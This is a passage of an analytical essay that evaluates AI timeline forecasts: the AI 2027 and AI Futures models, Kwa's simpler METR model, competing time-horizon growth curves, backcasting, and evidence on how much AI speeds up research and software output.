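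The advice to combine forecasts probably carries over best, because it doesn't depend on knowing which model is right. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues began assigning weights to three ways of estimating how much effective compute an automated coder needs. One uses time horizons, another AI companies' revenue, and the third coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up those companies' programmers. The three gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But all three estimates feed into the same model of chips, staff and research feedback, so a mistake in that model would affect all three dates.

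### A model with eight parameters

Kwa built his simpler model for METR in about 15 hours, partly because he found the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model hard to follow. His model consists of three equations:

S′ = R × S^(1 − b)

R = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

As before, S is software efficiency, R is research effort, and b measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. L is human labour, C is computing power, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. L is divided by 1 − f because people work only on the remaining tasks. The exponents α and ζ determine how much research effort increases with labour and with computing power.

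C × S is effective compute. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a fraction between 0 and 1, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks. The value of v determines how fast automation proceeds after that. Research feedback is the loop through all three equations. Better software raises f, so people can concentrate on fewer tasks, and software then improves faster.

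Kwa drew the uncertain values at random from these ranges:

| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Tasks that AI could do in January 2026 (f) | 25% to 50% |
| Slowness of automation (1/v) | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's share of the exponents, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Sum of the exponents, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Difficulty of further improvements (b) | 0.3 to 1 |
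| Human labour (L) | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Computing power (C) | 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then slows from 2-fold to 1.25-fold by 2058 |

Kwa made three deliberately conservative assumptions. He left out accelerating horizon growth, let automation approach 100% without reaching it (unlike the AI Futures Model), and assumed that AI's work on one task can't make up for a shortage of human work on another. He pointed out that one simplification has the opposite effect, because his equation lets abundant computing power make up for scarce labour more easily than the AI Futures Model does.

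The median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is 2032. In most simulations, research output by 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level. The automation date is most sensitive to b and v. Setting b to 0.9 delays it to about 2034, and Kwa found that only a high b together with slow automation would delay it past 2036.

A forecast in the early 2030s therefore doesn't require accelerating horizon growth. Research feedback also has a fairly small effect on the date. At the midpoints of Kwa's ranges, the equations reach 99% automation in early 2033. If AI's help to researchers stays at its January 2026 level while everything else follows the same equations, they reach it about nine months later.

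The effect is small because α is only about 0.21 at those midpoints. When AI can do 99% of the tasks, people put a hundred times as much labour into each remaining one, but this makes research effort only 2.6 times as large. Most of the growth in research effort in this model comes from computing power, which grows roughly 250-fold by 2033 and raises research effort more than fortyfold.

Kwa went too far in concluding that any reasonable timelines model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it. He took his ranges partly from other timelines models, so his agreement with them is not independent confirmation. His model also needs its own unmeasured link between effective compute and automation. At the midpoint of his range for v, going from automating half of the tasks to automating 99% takes about 500,000 times as much effective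 compute, and no one has observed anything close to that range.

He has replaced guesses about d and the necessary time horizon with guesses about v and f. The advantage is that researchers can look for evidence on v and f by recording which tasks AI takes over each year.

### How the forecasts moved

Critics of the *AI 2027* forecast can point to how often it has changed. The 2025 corrections moved the horizon-extension median back by more than two years, the replacement model moved it back further, and during 2026 the dates came forward again. The forecasters' overall medians, which include their adjustments for whatever the models leave out, moved less:

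| Date of forecast | Lifland | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2030 | 2028 |
| December 2025 | 2032 | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | About a year and a half earlier | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | January 2030 | November 2027 |

The first row is for a superhuman coder and the others are for an automated coder. The April 2026 figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). After sixteen months, Lifland's forecast had returned to 2030.

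Some of the apparent instability arose because the group displayed, and readers compared, three different things: the dates in the scenario, the output of a model with one person's inputs, and another person's overall view. The group switched its website's default settings from Lifland's to Kokotajlo's to reduce this confusion, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

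A forecaster is right to revise a forecast when new evidence arrives, but the move to later dates in December 2025 came mostly from better modelling. Leaving out diminishing returns was already a mistake in April, so the April simulations understated the uncertainty.

Such errors are common in this field. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which inspired much of the 2025 model, originally had a median of about 2040 for AI that transforms the economy. The AI Futures Project says correcting some of the Full Takeoff Model's key parameters moves the median to about 2030.

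A sequence of revisions can also show whether someone updates properly. Forecasters who can predict that their next revision will be to an earlier date should already have moved their forecast earlier. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote in the AI Futures Project's announcement that he had private information that would probably shorten his timelines. He left his median unchanged and planned to revisit it within three months. By April he had brought it forward by more than a year. The December median was later than the date he actually expected, though it is understandable that he waited to see the full evidence.

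More evidence does not always narrow a forecast, either. In reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said that another year of data should reduce its uncertainty on average but could increase it if progress looked slow. A later median puts more of the distribution in years when the supply of chips and staff grows more slowly, which spreads the dates out.

In the August 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues also accepted part of the case for simplicity. They agreed that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, and that disagreement about accelerating horizon growth can lead to vastly different forecasts. They now preferred to use coding uplift, and offered a model with three parameters. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the gain over unaided work (uplift minus 1), and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. On these estimates, the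 gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

That model is easy to check but still depends on judgement. If the present uplift is 1.2 instead of 2, the gain starts at 0.2 and the date moves to May 2029.

### The surprise of November 2026

Three months later the forecasters revised their dates again, this time because of evidence about research feedback. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters calculated that AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. Their August model had given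 a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% probability, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group.

All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. This milestone, which comes after the automated coder, is an AI that makes human researchers unnecessary. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

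The forecast was too low, whereas critics of unmeasured accelerations had warned that including them would make forecasts too high. The December 2025 rebuild made the error worse by weakening early research feedback. The older model, with its programming error corrected and Lifland's central values in the superexponential case, puts the overall pace in November 2026 at about one and a half times that of 2024. Although the older model is cruder, it was closer than the rebuilt one to METR's estimate of this one quantity.

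Kwa's conservative model does no better. At the midpoints of his ranges, AI speeds up software research by about 20% in November 2026, when it can do a little over half of the tasks. It would have to do about 92% of them to speed up research by a factor of 1.7. If METR is right, simplicity and caution made the modeled acceleration too small.

A model can be too fast on the parts with data and too slow on a part without any, as the *AI 2027* scenario was. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on quantities people had measured all along was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%. But on the unmeasured speed-up from AI, Lifland and colleagues put Anthropic five months ahead of the scenario.

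The group compared several methods for its new forecast. Extending the recent rate of improvement in AI's research taste, with no further speed-up, gives a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027. Extending employees' own estimates of their uplift gives mid-2028. The full model gives February 2027 if the group keeps only the simulations that match METR's estimate. This last result needs caution because those simulations come from the far edge of a distribution whose prediction had just failed. The forecasters had not yet reached firm conclusions about why it failed.

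Not everyone thought the evidence justified so large a change. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. He thought many people had earlier failed to take the AI companies' own statements seriously and were now correcting for it. If so, part of the jump in November was overdue. But other well-informed people had also expected less. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

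Outsiders can't fully check the estimate behind the revision. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Data from other companies show less dramatic progress. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real tasks AI completes inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than either the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's trend implied.

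Anthropic's faster progress also has a rival explanation. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began large-scale training of models that reason step by step. Anthropic's progress did the same about a year later. Each company sped up once, and nobody credited AI assistance for OpenAI's jump. If Anthropic just got the benefit of the same training method later, research feedback explains much less of its acceleration, and the forecasters would have to reverse much of their November revision.

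## Can the record so far tell the competing curves apart?

In June 2025, titotal fitted two curves to METR's 80% time horizons. Both were superexponential, each had three adjustable parameters, and they matched the data almost equally well. One was the *AI 2027* curve without research feedback, in which every doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed percentage. Its best fit has a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes, a first doubling of 4.6 months and later doublings that each take 8.4% less time. He called the other "quadexp", because its exponent contains a squared term:

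H = 9.5 minutes × 2^(2.17t + 0.1t²)

Here t is the number of years since the forecast began in April 2025. The squared term makes quadexp accelerate gently, so its doubling time falls from 5.5 months at the start to 3.8 months five years later.

| Years from April 2025 | Quadexp | Each doubling 8.4% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.8 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| −3 | 12 seconds | 11 seconds |
| 0 | 9.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
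| 2 | 4 hours | 15 hours |
| 3 | 27 hours | 680 hours |
| 4 | 200 hours | 800 working years |
| 4.6 | 690 hours | infinite |

Over the six years before the forecast, the curves never differ by more than about 14%, which is far less than the uncertainty in METR's measurements. By the end of 2029, the horizon is about four months of work on one curve and infinite on the other.

titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story about which data to trust, and worked out when each would reach the two forecasters' thresholds for a superhuman coder.

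| Curve | Reasoning behind it | 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperexponential | Each doubling takes 20% less time; the earliest points don't count | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* superexponential | Jurkovic's central values, with research feedback | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| "New normal" | The fast pace of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | The simplest gentle acceleration that fits all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
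| METR's exponential | The long-run pace continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| "Last gasp" | Growth levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

He endorsed none of the six and didn't consider them equally likely. The AI Futures Project liked this part of his critique and wrote that it would have fit on the group's own blog. But titotal concluded that the forecasters had chosen a narrow range of possibilities without enough evidence, while the group concluded that more people should write detailed scenarios.

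The two fastest curves have since failed as forecasts of a superhuman coder. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's coding agents still failed more than half of the research tasks that take people two to four hours. The *AI 2027* curve that titotal drew included the programming error in the published code, so its failure is stronger evidence against that code than against the model the forecasters intended.

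### Running the model backwards

In a backcast, a modeller runs a forecast backwards from its start date and compares the result with the past. If horizons double every five months in the forecast, they halve every five months in the backcast. titotal thought this was a fair test because 2025 isn't a special year and someone who had started the simulation in 2022 should get the same relative speeds.

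His backcast exposed a fault in how the 2025 code calculated the progress multiplier. With Lifland's values, the published code used

multiplier = 1.1 × (8.5/1.1)^x,

where x is the share of the required progress already made. Lifland had meant to interpolate the multiplier minus 1. The error made the multiplier too high on the way to the milestone and too low in the past, where x is negative. The published formula falls below 1 about two months before the start of the superexponential forecast, and it keeps falling towards zero. A multiplier below 1 would mean that AI tools were slowing researchers down.

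With Jurkovic's values, titotal got a multiplier of about 0.6 for 2022. Jurkovic had guessed that AI tools made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster between 2022 and 2024. Titotal calculated that the published formula would give 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025 only if the forecasters lowered the multiplier at the milestone to 1.17, which is hardly an acceleration. The intended formula avoids this problem because it approaches 1 in the past and never goes below it.

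Correcting the error delayed the forecast by nine months and changed which growth curve matched the past. The error had made research in earlier years run much more slowly, which stretched the backcast over a longer period. As a result, the exponential curve looked decent and the superexponential one looked poor. After the correction, the superexponential curve fitted the old horizons well. The exponential curve missed the three earliest points by more than before, though it fitted the points from 2024 onwards better. The AI Futures Project admitted that the good superexponential fit was "in significant part due to luck", because nobody had checked it before publication, and checking it would have revealed the bug.

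The group also compared the corrected multiplier with estimates from six people, including Lifland and Kokotajlo, of how much earlier AI models had sped up research. It collected these estimates before looking at the result, and the corrected curve was roughly consistent with them. However, the estimates were also guesses, so the comparison shows only that the model matches its makers' beliefs about the past.

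The two sides still disagree about how much a backcast should count. titotal thinks the central curve should pass close to the data and the real horizons shouldn't sit at the edge of the model's range. He also criticised the forecasters for leaving GPT-2 and GPT-3 off a published graph. They had told him that those models' horizons were too short to be meaningful, but they kept GPT-3.5, whose horizon was eight seconds. The curve looked worse with the two points restored.

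The AI Futures Project gives the early data points less weight because METR measured them with a separate set of very short tasks. It also warns against tying a forecast too closely to one noisy series that combines three benchmarks, especially since the trend could change.

The group's distrust of two-second horizons is reasonable, but the early points are also the most useful for detecting a bend, because a gentle bend only becomes visible over a long period. Forecasters who want to exclude these points should decide before they see which curve the exclusion would favor. Even with every point included, a good backcast is weak support for a model, since titotal's two curves would both produce one, but a bad backcast is more informative, as the bug showed.

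The group's replacement model starts its simulation in 2012, and the forecasters used backcasts to choose its structure and some of its values. This makes the model more realistic, but its fit to the past is no longer an independent test.

### Horizons since 2025

One early attempt to test the forecast on new data used the wrong curve. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter called this strong evidence against *AI 2027*, because a graph on its website showed the horizon reaching four hours by the end of the year. That graph was an illustration separate from the forecast, and a coding error had made its curve rise too quickly in 2025.

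The model itself implied much less. With Lifland's central values and no research feedback, the model's 80% horizon for the end of November 2025 is 55 minutes if growth is superexponential and 51 if it is exponential. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out that month, was about 42 minutes. Both curves were too high, and the four-minute gap between them was far too small for METR to detect.

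METR also tracks 50% horizons, and the table gives some of its results. The first four come from the January 2026 release of Time Horizon 1.1, in which METR (2026) revised its task suite and increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

| AI model | Released or tested | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
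| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

In January, METR estimated that AI models' time horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models by making the fitted success curves too flat or too steep. The correction lowered some horizons by up to 20%. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, or about a month of progress at the 89-day rate.

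By February 2026, AI models could do so many of the tasks in even the new suite that METR (2026) called it "nearly saturated". METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has warned since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The Mythos figure is therefore a lower bound, and it can't show whether growth was speeding up or slowing down by then.

titotal later remarked that METR's exponential had held up better than the *AI 2027* curves against the 2026 data. He was right about the steepest curves, but METR's long-run pace was too slow. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour in February 2025, a doubling time of 207 days gives about three hours by the time Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. A doubling time of four months gives about seven hours, which is closer to the measured twelve. The comparison is rough because it uses only two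 AI models, but it favours the "new normal" exponential over the one METR originally fitted.

In November 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presented new evaluations of public AI models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes tasks far longer than those in the original suite, and some that are more open-ended. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, its staff did not consider any of the results useful. Even if the curve for coding tasks is clear, progress on the work of an AI researcher may follow a different one.

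### A step, a bend or a change of tasks?

The three doubling times in METR's January table get shorter with each later starting date. Either a steady acceleration or a single jump in pace could produce this pattern. Suppose horizons doubled every 210 days until the end of 2023 and every 89 days from then until the end of 2025. The average doubling time through 2025 would be 151 days measured from the start of 2019, 110 from the start of 2023 and 89 from the start of 2024.

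A step could plausibly have come from reinforcement learning, a form of training in which an AI attempts tasks and learns from whether it succeeds. AI companies greatly increased its use around 2024. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons have grown about tenfold a year since then, compared with threefold before. It forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of companies' computing power and can no longer grow so much faster than other uses. Kwa and colleagues had also warned in 2025 that this training might provide only a one-time boost, in which case the recent pace would be temporary.

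The record supports continuing acceleration only if the doubling time has kept falling since 2024. Estimates over such short periods depend heavily on a few AI models. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Even with a single pair of measurements, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes and GPT-5's 26 minutes at 80% success, the result depends on the start date. Counting from Claude's release in late February 2025 gives a doubling time of about seven months. Counting from the start of April, when the forecasters published their model with 15 minutes as its starting value, gives a little over five. The AI Futures Project reported four months for the count from April, but it had left out one of the months before GPT-5's release in August.

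Changes in the tasks can also make the slope steeper. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's original suite and 3 hours and 34 minutes on the revised suite, an increase of more than half. If a revision raises the horizons of recent models more than those of older ones, the fitted growth becomes faster even though the models themselves are the same.

Even on a fixed suite of tasks, doublings of the time horizon may not all require the same improvement in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that, in METR's data, difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Within the easy range, a small improvement in ability produced several doublings. A forecaster who estimated d from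 that range would find doublings getting easier, then suddenly harder at the end of it. The reanalysis doesn't dispute that measured horizons grew exponentially, but its result is a reason to doubt that any single value of d describes the whole curve.

### A second measure of progress

The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't depend on how long tasks take people, so it provides a partial check on METR's trend. The best score on it began to rise faster around April 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the score has since grown by about 15 points a year, 90% faster than before. With data up to September 2026, Epoch estimated growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

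This looks more like a step than a continuing acceleration. But it doesn't rule out accelerating horizon growth, because the AI Futures Project expects the index to rise steadily with effective compute even if horizon doublings get easier. If AI were speeding up research enough to make effective compute grow much faster, however, the index should bend upwards too.

Epoch also cautions that the three measures that showed a speed-up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, but it had only about a year of results from before the change and could easily have missed one.

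Anthropic's internal index of the same kind has sped up again. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that the company's benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. Zvi notes that data from Anthropic's released models alone could still fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in pace before or after, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. The public record can therefore be too sparse to distinguish a single jump from an acceleration even when a company's internal data might be sufficient, and outsiders see those data only if the company shares them.

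### Formal comparisons of the curves

Statisticians can compare curves by how well each predicts results it wasn't fitted to. Jonas Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, did this with METR's results on individual tasks. He used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. He modeled the growth of AI ability over time with four curves. In the linear model, ability rises by the same amount each year and horizons grow exponentially. The quadratic curve accelerates, the power law can speed up or slow down, and the fourth curve levels off.

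All four predicted the data about equally well. The table gives the dates at which the 50% horizon crosses two thresholds, with 95% intervals.

| Growth of ability | Crosses 1 month | Crosses 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
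| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a finite date. He gave the statistical model a prior, a range of plausible dates chosen before seeing the data, and the data hardly changed it. METR's results therefore contain almost no information about when horizons might become infinite, if they ever do. They do provide a little evidence that any bend in the trend is upward, because the fitted power law was superexponential and gave no support to subexponential growth.

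A METR researcher objected that Moss had used only the newer data and that some of his curves would fit the years before 2023 badly. Moss repeated the analysis with all the data back to 2019. The four curves still fit about equally well, although none followed the kink in the data closely. He hadn't tested a line with a single break, which is the obvious way to model a step.

In METR's comparison, an exponential curve fitted the data for AI models released up to March 2025 much better than either a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity on a finite date. This counts against the hyperbola METR tried, but titotal's fitted *AI 2027* curve also reaches infinity on a finite date and follows the data closely, so the comparison doesn't rule out every curve of this kind.

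*AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) argues for the opposite bend, fitting an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons to estimate when growth starts to slow. There were too few data points to hold any back for testing. The fit minimises squared errors in the horizons themselves, so the few longest ones largely determine the curve's shape. METR considers such fits unreliable because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, and small differences in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. Two weeks after the paper appeared, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 at about twelve hours, more than twice the horizon of Opus 4.5. Growth had not slowed by then, although one could refit the S-curve with a higher ceiling.

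The answer also depends on how a horizon is defined. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing AI with people's success rate at each task length, rather than with a fixed 50%. People fail more often on long tasks too, so AI looks better by this standard. The post finds little support so far in METR's measure for a horizon that becomes infinite on a finite date, but more in the human-relative measure. In a later discussion, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, the same author cites a statistical score that favours the hyperbolic curve for the human-relative measure, even after penalising extra parameters. METR gives the human success rates little weight because the people it hired had little incentive to finish long tasks. If many of them gave up, part of the acceleration in the human-relative measure reflects their motivation.

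The average pace is fairly secure despite these disputes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, failed attempts and tasks that nobody completed, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were less stable, because a systematic error as large as the normal variation between people would multiply or divide them all by 2.3. The analysis couldn't test whether stronger people worked on the harder tasks. If they did, those tasks would look too short, and METR would underestimate how fast horizons are growing.

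### Measurements that could separate them

Later measurements will tell the curves apart, but not immediately. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 5.3 hours and assumes that, without research feedback, the horizon doubles every four months.

| | d = 1 | d = 0.95 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 12 months (late 2026) | 43 hours | 48 hours | 56 hours |
| After 24 months (late 2027) | 340 hours | 660 hours | 2,200 hours |

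In late 2026, the strongest acceleration in the table puts the horizon only 30% above plain exponential growth, too little for METR to detect. A year later it is more than six times as high as under exponential growth, but the horizon for d = 0.95 is still within a factor of two of the exponential one. To tell the curves apart, METR would need tasks that take people hundreds or thousands of hours, and the longest in its original suite took about thirty.

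If an AI completes most of the longest tasks, its 50% horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to one half, lies beyond the data. The estimate then depends on the assumed shape of the curve and a handful of very hard tasks. The 80% horizon is four to six times shorter, so using it postpones the problem by two doublings or a little more, but researchers disagree more about its value. For a model that was probably Claude Opus 4.5, METR got 42 minutes and Moss got about five. Moss's estimate was lower because he asked how often an AI succeeds on a randomly chosen task and found that tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty. A statistician who works with METR defined the horizon as Moss did but got values about twice METR's.

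Timing people on longer tasks also takes a lot of labor. METR typically has about four people attempt each task. For twenty tasks of 340 hours, that would take around 27,000 hours, or nearly fourteen working years, and each attempt would last two months. METR has relied on estimates instead. The statistician recalled that people had actually completed only about five of the thirty longest tasks in the suite. He had also heard that, where both figures existed, only about 60% of estimates came within a factor of three of the measured time. A factor of three is 1.6 doublings, or more than six months of progress at four months per doubling. The estimates could hide a real acceleration if evaluators underestimate long projects more than short ones, as people often do, or create the appearance of one if evaluators have the opposite bias.

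METR's November update also uses estimated times for its longest tasks. The update extends the range of the measurements, but the lengths of those tasks are now partly a matter of judgement.

Data from real work avoid the problem of artificial tasks, but the same improvement can still look fast or slow depending on the success rate chosen. Between March and October 2026, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those of four to eight. Fitting a curve like METR's to each month's two figures puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling time of five months. The 80% horizon, which Naam used to argue that real-world progress is much slower than the forecasts, rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These are rough extrapolations, since each curve is fitted to only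 two points.

Even if the dates showed a clear upward bend, forecasters couldn't tell from them what caused it, because research feedback and accelerating horizon growth both make horizons double sooner. To tell the two apart, forecasters need to know how much effective compute each doubling took. AI companies don't publish this, but the Epoch index might be a substitute if the AI Futures Project is right about how it relates to effective compute. If each doubling of the horizon took fewer index points than the last, d would be below 1. If each doubling took the same number of points but the index rose faster, the cause would be faster growth in effective compute, from research feedback or more chips.

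## How far can AI's effect on research speed be measured?

A backtest starts a model in the past and compares its output with what happened. Kwa thought backtesting his METR model was probably infeasible, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

In the 2025 forecast, AI's help made overall progress only 5% faster at the start, which left little to detect. A speedup of that size would shorten the doubling time for time horizons from, for example, 207 days to 197. Both figures fall within METR's 95% interval of 166 to 240 days, and the horizon data fit both equally well. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project still said that the size of AI's current effect was unclear, though probably above zero.

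Forecasters can still separately test what such a model assumes about how much research work AI can do, how much more research that produces, and how much the extra research improves AI. These tests are weaker than a backtest, because a model can combine roughly correct assumptions in the wrong way. Most of the evidence so far is about how much research work AI can do, and it takes several steps to get from that to the speed of AI progress.

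### From faster tasks to faster progress

Suppose a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week writing code, and AI makes the coding ten times as fast. The coding now takes 2 hours instead of 20, so the same week's work takes 22 hours, and the researcher is about 1.8 times as fast overall. Even if the coding took no time, the researcher would be only twice as fast, because the other 20 hours of work remain.

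Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, if AI does a fraction f of the work in negligible time, the overall speed-up is 1/(1 − f). Kwa guessed that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which makes researchers' labour worth 1.33 to 2 times as much as it would be without AI.

Research increases less than proportionally with labour, so Kwa's model raises labour to a power below 1. If the exponent is 0.25, doubling effective labour multiplies research effort by 2^0.25, or about 1.19. The table shows how strongly the result depends on the exponent.

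| Increase in effective labour | Exponent 0.1 | Exponent 0.25 | Exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.07 | 1.19 | 1.41 |
| 4-fold | 1.15 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| 10-fold | 1.26 | 1.78 | 3.16 |

These figures are progress multipliers because, at any given level of software, research effort determines how fast software improves. Kwa's ranges for f and the exponent imply a multiplier between 1.03 and 1.27 in January 2026.

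At Kwa's growth rates of fivefold a year for software and 2.6-fold for computing power, software supplies about 63% of the growth in effective compute, measured in factors of ten. Software progress that is 19% faster therefore makes effective compute grow about 12% faster. The same calculation gives a gain of only about 10% for the researcher above, whose labour became 1.8 times as effective when AI made coding ten times as fast.

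The calculation can also be run backwards, to find how much effective labour would have to rise to produce a given speedup. For AI to make software progress 1.7 times as fast, as the AI Futures forecasters inferred for Anthropic in November 2026, effective labour would have to rise about eightfold with an exponent of 0.25, but less than threefold with an exponent of 0.5. A survey that found a threefold gain in labour could therefore confirm or contradict their estimate, depending on the exponent, which the survey doesn't measure.

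A "threefold gain" from AI has more than one meaning. AI could be as useful as having every researcher think and type three times as fast, which forecasters call serial acceleration, or as useful as having three times as many researchers, which they call parallel acceleration. Serial acceleration is more useful, since three people can't always do in one week what one person does in three weeks. A reader commenting on the Redwood Research blog points out that neither comparison is quite right. People working at triple speed would still write less code than people with AI, because writing code by hand would still be time-consuming for them, and they would spend the extra time on other work.

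AI also changes which work people do. When a task takes less time, people do more of it, including work that wasn't worth doing before. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported change in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times. METR had expected the gain in speed to be larger than the gain in value.

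Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Anthropic had long put off this kind of work and would hardly have assigned someone to it for four years, so the fixes, though useful, were probably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

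### More code, few more releases

The best data on how gains from AI shrink between a task and a finished product come from ordinary software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They combined the public record with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools, then estimated how much developers' output changed after they adopted three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

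| Output | After adopting all three kinds of tool, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

AI's effect on these developers' productivity looks transformative when measured in lines of code but modest when measured in releases. This comparison slightly exaggerates the drop. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), notes that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because these can't release software. It is fairer to compare the 30% rise in releases with the 140% rise in commits with the other two kinds of tool.

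Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks, since people still have to review changes and decide what to ship. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it. This elasticity measures how easily more of one input makes up for a lack of the other, and is unrelated to the exponent of 0.25 above. If the two inputs start with equal weight, doubling AI's output raises the final result by 21%, and unlimited AI output raises it by only 26%. Kwa's formula sets the elasticity between labour and computing power at 1, which puts no such limit on the gains from extra labour.

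Developers in the study chose when to adopt the tools, so it wasn't a randomised trial. Many developers who seemed not to use AI were using it privately, so the researchers compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. Other changes during that year could therefore be mistaken for effects of AI. The researchers checked for this by applying the same method to coding tools without AI. They could judge software quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, and had no data on software that companies build for internal use.

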